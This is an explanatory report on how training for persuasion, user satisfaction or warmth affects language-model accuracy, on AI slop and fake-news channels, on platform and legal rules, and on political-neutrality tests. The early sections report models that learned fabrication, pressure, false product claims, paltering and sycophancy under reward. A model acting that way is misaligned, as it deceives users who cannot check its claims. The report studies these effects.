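Wei and colleagues then examined which of 42 strategies were associated with larger changes in belief across 8,800 persuasion attempts, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror were among the strongest, though some honest strategies, including logical argument, also did well. The reward made no distinction between honest and dishonest strategies, so training could settle on whichever was easier to find. These are correlations,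 but there is no similar evidence about which strategies won for the social media posts.

The training pressure was also greater than in El and Zou's experiment. Their models made a single pass over the winners, while the prosecutor models trained for 100 steps on a task that required them to argue for conviction even when the evidence was thin. Making a weak case convincing sometimes requires dishonesty, which a news post doesn't need to be popular.

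### Persuasion, satisfaction and warmth

Three other experiments had different training targets. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose prompts for political persuasion lowered accuracy, also tried two kinds of training. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained for user satisfaction. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) changed only the tone of the training examples.

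| Experiment | Target | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing replies | The reply most likely to change the user's opinion | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, copying conversations | Conversations that had changed opinions most | Share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points |
| Liang and colleagues | Immediate user satisfaction | False claims that a product lacking a feature had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9% |
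| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warm wording, with no audience reward | Wrong answers rose by 7.43 points on average |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. With open Llama models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate, and added about one checkable claim to each.

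The false claims were probably a by-product of supplying more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.51 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than those with the same total number of claims but fewer false ones. Users responded to the amount of information, and models that produced more of it tended to make more of it up. In the conditions most favourable to persuasion, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from roughly one to six or seven.

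Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, and the models became more accurate but no more persuasive. One likely reason for the gain in accuracy is that some of the conversations came from stronger, better-informed models such as GPT-4o. In El and Zou's experiment, by contrast, the models trained on their own posts. A blogger may therefore get better results by fine-tuning a model on popular articles by careful writers than on the model's own most popular output.

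OpenAI's own training produced a larger fall in accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about that training to link the fall to any particular reward.

Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as assistants in an imaginary online shop, before and after training them for immediate user satisfaction. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature and could see only the prices. The cheapest product had the feature in some cases and lacked it in others, and in the rest the assistant had no information either way.

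Before training, the newer of the two models told customers that the cheapest product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it did not, and in 20.9% of the cases where the model could not know. After training, these rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. Under the formula above, false answers had a clear advantage, because good news pleased customers and they could not check it before giving their rating.

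Liang and colleagues also compared the models' statements with their internal estimates of what was true, inferred from the probabilities behind their answers to multiple-choice questions. These estimates had not become much less accurate, but the models' statements matched them less closely. When Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether particular fabricated claims were true, however, the models labeled the same claims true more often as training progressed. If that happens to a model that writes scripts, asking it to check its own work will also become less useful.

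The shop assistants also relied more on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as saying that a fund has had strong returns while leaving out its high risk. After training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than the other three kinds of misleading language in the study. A test that looks only for invented numbers would miss it. But the human raters often disagreed about what counted as misleading language, so these results are weaker evidence than the counts of false product claims.

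Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth without using audience reactions. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts, and fine-tuned five models on the results. They then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Every model made more errors after being trained to be warm. The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average on unmodified questions was 7.43 points. The average increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but this explained very little of the difference in errors.

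Ibrahim and colleagues included the kind of control that *Moloch's Bargain* lacks. They rewrote the same answers in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on those. Error rates then ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, and that models learn the two habits together from human writing. If so, training a model to sound excited could bring in other habits of excited writers, such as rounding numbers up and leaving out doubts, though none of these studies tested that.

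The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* states the effect as a general fact in its title. The published version in *Nature* is worded more cautiously, saying that such training "can reduce accuracy".

### What real audiences reward

These experiments used simulated readers, survey participants or no audience at all. Training on real likes might have a different effect. El and Zou point out that real users know things that aren't in the post and can punish fabrications, which could reduce the problem.

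Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, provide some evidence of what viewers like. They collected 226,775 Brazilian videos about climate change and had GPT-4.1 label the persuasive strategies in each. After adjustment for video length and channel, videos with moral or emotional appeals received more likes per view, while those that relied on logical argument or cited authorities received fewer. The differences were small, with moral appeals raising likes by about 2.1%.

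A model trained on these likes would probably learn to moralise more and cite fewer experts. Its scripts would then be more sensational and harder to check, but not necessarily less accurate. Dong and colleagues labelled the videos' style of argument but not the accuracy of their claims, so their data cannot show whether false videos got more likes than accurate ones.

Anyone who wanted to train a model on likes would face few obstacles. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the job for campaign statements but accepted those for sales pitches and social media posts. But the social media training did little to make the model more popular. With the film-style characters as readers, its posts gained 1.66 points from rejection fine-tuning and lost 1 point with text feedback.

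## How much of this reaches the public, and how have platforms responded?

Researchers have rough counts of AI-made content on a few platforms, but they have no good estimate of how much of it is false and have only begun to judge how much harm the false content does. People often treat these three quantities as one in public debate about AI content.

### How much is AI-made?

For a recent study, *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, the video-editing software company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos in its feed (59%) as AI slop. The same test on a new YouTube account had found 104 in 500 (21%).

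Both percentages describe what one account was shown. The 500 videos were not a random sample, so the margin of error of about four percentage points that a random sample of that size would have does not apply. TikTok chooses a new user's videos partly by location and language, and adjusts the feed as the user scrolls, so a second account in another country might have produced a very different count. Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia*, published in August 2026, nevertheless gives the YouTube result as "more than 20% of videos that YouTube's algorithm shows to new users". Peters and Chin-Yee found the same kind of overgeneralisation in models' summaries.

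Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular TikTok tags in 20 categories. This is a separate sample, and the 59% does not describe it. The share of slop varied enormously by subject:

| Category | Share classed as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

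In the categories near the top, a narrator can talk over pictures. Three of these categories (science, health and history) consist largely of factual claims, whereas errors in fashion videos are rarely factual.

Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content that people generate automatically to collect views or sway political opinion. For its count, it used a simpler rule that included any video with obvious AI visuals and any low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voiceover. Under that rule, a careful explainer with AI illustrations could count as slop, while a person reading a model's script to the camera would not. Neither the definition nor the rule includes accuracy as a criterion. Kapwing's staff sorted the videos by eye, and the company describes no second count to check their judgement. Because Kapwing also gains publicity from a dramatic result, it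 would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

Text is easier to study at scale because software can estimate how much of it a model wrote. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector called EditLens to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors. Each post had at least 50 words and was published between June 2025 and February 2026. EditLens scores each text from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI wrote or edited it.

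When Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author, each increase of 0.1 in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held along the whole scale, a post written entirely by AI would get about 16% more than one written without it. Length accounted for 60% of the association and a lack of links for 34%. After adjusting for these and other features, the researchers found almost no relation between the AI score and total engagement. An author who wrote longer posts without links might therefore do just as well without AI.

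Missing links make it harder for readers to check a claim. A 0.1 increase in the AI score made a post 11.9% less likely to contain a link, and posts with links got 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts. LinkedIn's audience thus seems to engage more with posts that are harder to verify, though the study does not establish whether readers dislike links or the platform shows posts with links to fewer people.

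Wu and colleagues also followed authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often in the second half of their posting history and got 5.6% more engagement per post. But authors whose scores fell also posted more often, by 4.5%, so AI can explain only part of the extra output. The study is observational, and someone who starts using a model may also have decided to take LinkedIn more seriously. The researchers measured the posts' length, tone, topic and popularity, but not whether they were true.

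### How much is false, and how much harm does it do?

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact with the University of Westminster, is about falsehood, but it cannot give a rate either. Full Fact analysed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, fake audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. Of these, 94 gave a substantively false or misleading impression, and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

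That 84% is the share of seriously misleading items in a collection of misinformation that Full Fact itself calls a snapshot. Accurate AI-written articles could not have entered the collection, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI content is false. It also doesn't measure how accurately models write, because a faked photograph and a chatbot's wrong answer each count as one item.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) states that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, but the same caution applies to this figure. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, look doubtful and fit the time they have to investigate. The proportion can rise because there is more AI fakery, because it spreads further, or because fact-checkers have become better at spotting it.

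To judge harm, the team used a model from an earlier four-year research project. It asks whether a false claim could contribute to particular consequences, in fields that include:

- social unrest and vigilante violence
- abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial loss through scams
- damage to individual or public health
- attitudes to the police, climate policy and politics

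Forty-six of the 112 items had substantive potential to cause or contribute to at least one such consequence, and the other 66 had very little or none. So most of the misinformation in the sample probably caused no specific harm, although Full Fact argues that the 94 misleading items give people more reason to distrust information in general.

These are judgements of potential effects, and the team did not trace what happened to the people who saw the items. The 46 items also vary greatly in kind. A false health remedy could injure the few people who try it, while a video that slightly hardens millions of people's political views might never cause an identifiable injury.

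*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) covers a much larger sample of 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes. The AI-generated posts were more likely to go viral than the others, but slightly less believable and less harmful. They were also more often about entertaining subjects. A fake that people share because it is funny may get millions of views but mislead few people, so view counts are a poor measure of harm.

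Loss of trust is harder to measure. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) describes a YouGov poll for Full Fact in which only 3% of people said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. Nearly half said that political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions, but that question wasn't limited to AI-generated misinformation, and people may not know what changed their minds.

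For a better estimate, researchers would need to draw a random sample of AI-written scripts and articles, weight it by how many people saw each one, and check each statement the way Serra-Garcia's coders did. Without such a check, nobody can say how many of the 294 slop videos in Kapwing's TikTok feed contained a false claim.

### The invented collapse of Democratic-run states

In January 2026, President Trump posted two clips from a YouTube channel called @MeganWright62, which falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. CNN debunked the claim that month, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*. According to Semafor, the channel had used AI to assemble most of its videos, which showed companies fleeing California, shops running out of food and teachers resigning in large numbers.

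Other channels published similar stories. One, New York Reports, claimed in a video title that California's governor was "SHOCKED" as Wells Fargo left for Florida and took 16 billion with it. The video got nearly 300,000 views. Semafor traced its contents to unrelated local stories about the closure of a Wells Fargo branch in Iowa and a Bloomberg article about the bank opening a large office in South Florida. The channel also announced that JP Morgan had officially left New York, where the bank still has its global headquarters. Some channels reported the closure of Ford and General Motors factories in California, although neither had operated one there for decades.

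A model could have produced the Wells Fargo story by accident. If it was asked to explain why the bank was leaving California and was given two search results about the bank, it might have combined them into one event. This is a guess, because nobody outside the channel has seen the channel's prompts.

If the errors came only from careless summarising, some of the videos should have shown companies moving into California or leaving a Republican-run state, but none of Semafor's examples do. Someone must have chosen the theme, either by requesting stories of decline or by making more of whatever had drawn views. That doesn't prove that the operators intended each falsehood. They may not have cared whether the stories were true, and a model that accepts the premise of a prompt would have filled in the false details.

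In September 2026, *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described a related network in which paid actors read the scripts. One actor, who delivered political commentary from a kitchen table as "William", had also advertised a meat thermometer. Working with the research company Riddance AI, Tani linked about a dozen channels to Virelox, a company founded by Caleb Chan. The channels had more than 45 million views in total.

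The scripts shared phrases as well as topics. Seven accounts used the line "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five said something was "not a rounding error". This suggests a common template or model, but a team of human writers following a house style could also produce such repetition. An AI detector rated the descriptions of one channel's videos as "100%" AI-generated, but that result does not cover what the actors said. Chan had written on X about using "AI + systems, heavy emphasis on the AI part" to create two channels a day.

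Most claims in the videos concerned real events, and the worst departures from the facts were in the titles. One title said New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking as Hilton shut down $800 million of hotels, but the video argued that he was not panicking. Another said New York's governor was refusing to approve Mamdani's tax on second homes, which the governor had backed.

Here the operator's choices explain more than the model's errors. Most titles combined a Democratic politician's name, a verb in capitals and bad news. The host of Felmon's Talk Show had earlier attacked Trump in equally heated videos. When those began to lose viewers, the channel stopped posting, and the same man began attacking Democrats on New York Reports. Chan denies any connection to that second channel, but the switch looks more like a search for views than a political mission.

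Chan told Tani that Virelox was an independent publisher with more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts, and that it took no money from campaigns. According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026), Chan later called the coverage a "hit piece" and defended the videos as exposés of hypocritical socialists.

False war news has drawn an even larger audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network with synthetic presenters, model-written scripts and fabricated headlines about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In January 2026, one channel claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The view count covers all of the network's output, not just false claims.

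### When automated articles go wrong

Articles have reached the public through similar businesses. After three girls were murdered in Southport, England, in July 2024, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect, and riots followed the spread of false claims about the attacker. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, concluded that the site existed to make money. The site had used an AI service marketed for "passive income", according to The Independent's *Investigation urged into AI tools driving fake news to generate income* (2026), and AI had repackaged articles to make them more credible.

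These accounts do not establish where the name came from. If a model invented it, the name was an unsupported addition. If the site fed a social media rumour into its software, the model may have reproduced the source perfectly, and the fault lay in the choice of source. A check for factual drift would pass the article in that case. Either way, the site had a financial reason to publish fast, and a person could have waited for the police to confirm the name.

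A clearer failure by a model appeared in print in May 2025, when the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer reading list in a supplement bought from a syndicator. The model had invented ten of the 15 recommended books, giving them plausible titles and crediting them to real novelists such as Isabel Allende. Nobody involved had anything to gain from recommending imaginary books. The freelancer who compiled the list told 404 Media that it came from AI and that they had failed to check it. The syndicator and the newspaper also missed the errors.

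Errors sometimes remain even when a creator seems to care about the subject. Kapwing describes Chloe VS History, a TikTok series with an AI presenter and AI-generated scripts. Its creator, Jonathan Laramy, complained to Sky News that competitors' videos had mistakes "left, right, and center", but viewers have criticised his own series for historical inaccuracies.

### What the rules look for

Platforms and lawmakers have responded mainly with rules about repetition, purpose and origin. Few of the rules ask whether a script or article is accurate:

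| Measure | What it targets | Does accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's inauthentic-content rule | Templates, repetition and shock for views | In part: it covers deceptive imagery and narratives |
| YouTube's rule on AI personas | AI characters posing as human experts on sensitive topics | No |
| YouTube's spam policy | Large volumes of near-identical content | No |
| YouTube's likeness protection | Use of a person's face without permission | No |
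| YouTube's AI labels | Realistic AI-generated video | No |
| YouTube's principles for children's content | Several faults, including untrue or exaggerated content | Yes |
| Google Search's scaled-content policy | Many pages made mainly to win search rankings | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Undisclosed AI text on matters of public interest | No |

YouTube's inauthentic-content rule limits which channels can earn money. The rule got that name in July 2025, when YouTube clarified an older rule on "repetitious content". It covers content that looks as if it came from a template, and it applies to whole channels, so a creator who posts a run of similar videos can lose the income from every video on the channel.

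YouTube explained the rule again in July 2026. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) reports that the update did not forbid anything previously allowed. The new wording named three categories: generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas on sensitive topics. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reports that the revised guidance took effect on July 16 and does not ban AI video.

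The off-putting category comes closest to a rule against sensationalism. It covers emotionally manipulative formulas, videos designed to shock "for the sole purpose of getting views", and misleading images or narratives, such as a realistic fake of a celebrity's death. A video that tells a false story through visuals could therefore lose its income. An ordinary explainer that presents a correlation as a cause probably would not, unless it also looked manipulative or deceptive.

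The rule on personas covers AI characters that present themselves as human experts and give advice on health, law, money or politics. An AI "doctor" breaks it even if all its advice is correct. That may be sensible, since viewers can't ask such a doctor for credentials. But the rule protects viewers from a false identity, not from false advice, so a human presenter could read the same script and keep earning money.

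Children's content is the exception, because YouTube lists "sensational or misleading" children's videos among the low-quality kinds that can lose advertising income. It defines them as untrue, exaggerated or bizarre content that may confuse a young audience. That definition would cover "Your phone is wrecking your sleep!" in the script about the invented sleep study, but only if the video were made for children.

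Demonetisation also leaves the video online. According to an article in The Current, YouTube has allowed advertisements on all videos since 2021, including those whose creators receive no share of the revenue. A channel that loses its income has less reason to continue, but its existing videos can still reach people and carry advertising.

### The purge and the faceless creators

In January 2026, YouTube also terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Particle.news' *YouTube Purges Major 'AI Slop' Channels, Erasing About 4.7 Billion Views* gives a more cautious account, based on Kapwing's tracking since late 2025, in which eleven of the channels had disappeared and five remained without any videos. An estimate put the channels' combined earnings at $10 million a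 year. The Next Web describes their offence as mass-produced, low-effort content, so the removals are little indication of how often the channels had been wrong.

Creators who never show their faces say the crackdown has hurt them too. Many make voiceover explainers alone and did so long before AI video existed. The Next Web reports that YouTube's recommendations now favour videos with a human face on camera, which would penalise these creators whether or not they use AI. One creator with 1.7 million subscribers said of faceless creators in the same genre that "most of them are getting demonetised". This is one person's impression, and YouTube says it does not penalise videos for carrying an AI label. Outsiders cannot easily tell why a particular video lost viewers.

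If the recommendations do favour faces, they are a poor way to find bad scripts. Some faceless creators now hire cheap on-camera hosts through Fiverr and Upwork. The network that Tani described did the same with its AI-aided scripts, and Riddance's researchers believe it did so to avoid YouTube's AI labels. Such a system would give "William" more viewers and a careful anonymous science channel fewer.

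YouTube terminated 20 channels in that network, including all 13 that Semafor had named, for breaking its spam policies. According to a second article in The Next Web, those policies address volume and authenticity, not accuracy, and YouTube acted only after a news story, as it had in August. YouTube also removed New York Reports and similar channels for spam after Semafor flagged them.

The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, says that YouTube has removed more than 700 accounts since January through the likeness-protection programme, which alerts public figures when a video uses their face without permission. Many of those accounts carried false or misleading stories about California. But the programme would not cover a video about an imaginary Walmart closure if the governor never appeared in it.

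There are practical reasons for this indirect approach. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, and software can detect near-identical templates far more easily than anyone can check the videos' claims. A spam rule also lets the company avoid deciding which political claims are true. According to Semafor, platforms faced criticism for carrying health misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, and then a backlash when they removed some of it.

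Because the rules don't assess accuracy, they can penalize accurate videos and miss exaggerated ones. A channel that published one accurate paper summary a day in PaperTok's eight-scene format might look templated, and could lose its income unless it added enough commentary. A creator whose weekly videos are varied and well made but badly exaggerated runs little risk under the same rule.

Labels have a similar limit, because even a system that caught every AI video would miss an AI-written script read by a person. YouTube now labels realistic AI video automatically, using its own detection systems, embedded metadata and watermarks. An October 2025 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that platforms frequently failed to label AI images and videos.

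### Google Search and the EU's disclosure rule

For blog articles, the main deterrent is the loss of search traffic. In March 2024, Google introduced a policy against scaled content abuse, which means creating many pages that offer readers little value and are mainly meant to manipulate search rankings. The policy applies whether the pages are written by a model, written by freelancers or copied from other sites. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results.

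The owner of an automated keyword-to-blog workflow could publish a few useful, well-checked articles a month without breaking this policy. A thousand accurate pages that add nothing to what other sites provide could count as abuse, while a single false article on an otherwise original site would not. Separately from the spam policy, Google's ranking systems are designed to favour reliable pages.

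The European Union's AI Act instead requires disclosure. Under Article 50, anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also apply to publishers outside the EU when people use the output in the EU.

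A publisher need not disclose AI use if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. An article on a public health question posted by a fully automated workflow would normally need a label, but not if an editor reviews it first and the publisher takes responsibility for it.

The exception makes sense if reviewers read properly, since a named publisher then risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. But the article sets no standard of accuracy for the review. An editor who fixes the grammar and misses an invented statistic may still satisfy it, and the *Sun-Times* list shows that a text can pass through several professionals without being checked. The rule is also less clear for video. A published transcript is clearly text, but it is less obvious whether the duty covers an AI-written script when an actor speaks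 it.

Publishers have a commercial reason to prefer the exception. Wu and colleagues cite research in which labels disclosing AI content reduced engagement on TikTok. In other experiments they cite, people rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by humans.

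## What does it mean to require a model to be neutral?

A neutrality constraint is any rule that a model must not favour a side. Developers train such rules into their models, and a publisher who worries about exaggeration or complaints of bias may put one in the prompt instead of asking for a gripping article. But "neutral" can mean at least four different things, and a text can be neutral in one sense but not in others.

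### One request, four articles

Suppose a city closes Mill Street to cars for a six-month trial. Compared with the six months before, injuries fall from nine to four, and sales in the street's shops fall by 6%. The council will soon vote on whether to make the closure permanent, and a local blogger asks a model for a very short, neutral article about the plan.

| What "neutral" means | Resulting text | What is still wrong with it |
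|---|---|---|
| Unemotional wording | The city should close Mill Street to cars for good. Injuries fell from nine to four during the trial. | Takes a side and omits the shops |
| Fair coverage of positions | Parents are thrilled that injuries fell from nine to four. Shopkeepers are furious that sales fell by 6%. The parents have the better case. | Emotional, and gives a verdict |
| No verdict of its own | Injuries on Mill Street fell from nine to four during the trial. The council votes next month. | Omits the shops |
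| Refusal of the subject | I can't write about disputed local policies. The council's website has details of the plan. | Tells readers nothing about the dispute |

Most readers would probably accept the text without a verdict as neutral, even though it gives them only the figure that favours the closure. An article that avoids opinions can still be unbalanced in the facts it includes.

An article that gives both figures in plain words and adds nothing else would meet every requirement of neutrality except refusal. A blogger who wants such an article should ask for each of those requirements by name, because "be neutral" doesn't specify which ones to meet.

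### Where the rules come from

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the 2025 rules, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, defaults that a user can change, so a blogger can still ask ChatGPT for an openly one-sided column about Mill Street.

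TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it "naive or disingenuous" to imply that important context can be separated from controversy. The Mill Street example supports this, since whether to mention the shops is a question of context and also what the two sides would mainly argue about.

Anthropic describes its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, as the "final authority" on its vision for the model, and uses it at several stages of training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives more specific guidance. Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually make it in terms that its supporters would recognise. This guidance covers wording,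 coverage and verdicts, and Anthropic's tests count refusal as a fault.

During training, Anthropic rewards answers that fit written character traits. One of them is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. On Claude.ai, the company also uses a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation starts. Developers who connect their own software to Claude need not follow these standards and can set their own stance, within Anthropic's usage policy.

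Automated blogs usually run on such connections, so the publisher's prompt can matter more than the rules for the chatbot. The instruction "Keep a neutral tone and do not express opinions" calls for calm wording and no verdict, but a model could follow it and still leave out the shops.

Some critics see the rules as political. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* cites a trait about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" and concludes that Anthropic is adapting Claude to current US political demands. Fortune (2025) also linked the announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The full trait puts traditional values "alongside more progressive viewpoints", and Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, before that administration took office. But it does not date each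 trait, so the timing doesn't show whether this one was a response to political demands.

The US government has set neutrality terms for the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply its two principles:

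- **Truth-seeking**: models must answer factual questions truthfully and "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality**: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers towards an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

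Since December 11, 2025, agencies have had to include these terms in every new order for a language model. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. A May letter from the Department of Energy (2026) applies the principles to the department's purchases. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise.

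These rules do not bind private blogs, and even a federal employee may prompt a model for partisan text. The rules could still affect bloggers indirectly if a developer trains one model to suit both the government and everyone else.

### How developers score neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for these faults:

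- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- declining a political question without a valid reason

The worst scores for older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, a drop of only 0.03 to 0.04 on the full scale. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

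OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, bias would still be rare, appearing in fewer than one in 575 political responses.

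An article reposted by aggregoctt, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and only lists behaviours it wants to stop. That description is fair, though the list at least lets outsiders see what the score includes. For people who publish articles, a more serious gap is that OpenAI left web search out of the test, so it doesn't check whether a model picks all its sources from one side.

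Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compares answers in pairs. The model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, for example to write a persuasive essay for each. There are 1,350 pairs, which cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the first set of results on three measures:

- **Even-handedness**: whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
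- **Opposing perspectives**: whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals**: whether the model declines to help.

The table gives the even-handedness scores, with later results for newer Claude models:

| Model | Published | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | Yes | 96% |
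| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | Yes | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | 98.3% |

The September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which attributes the gain to fairer handling of requests for funny political stories and for persuasion. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of the test's political prompts, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated that model slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

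By October, Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result on the pages it checked. The site, which is machine-run, tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own. A judge from outside Anthropic rated the answers even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a score of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 98%, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99%.

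A high score means the model treats the two sides alike across a pair, but each answer can still be one-sided. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers. A model that wrote equally strong articles for and against closing Mill Street would do well on the main measure, although the blogger would see only the one they asked for. The articles could also pass if both contained equally convincing invented statistics, because the test doesn't score accuracy separately.

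The choice of grader seems to matter less than one might expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but the models' agreement could mean that they share the same blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap between the two graders was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request, so the graders were to some extent applying different senses of "neutral".

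### Is full neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral. Part of their case comes from political philosophy:

1. Neutrality rests on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks equally.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a political position.
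3. Saying or doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
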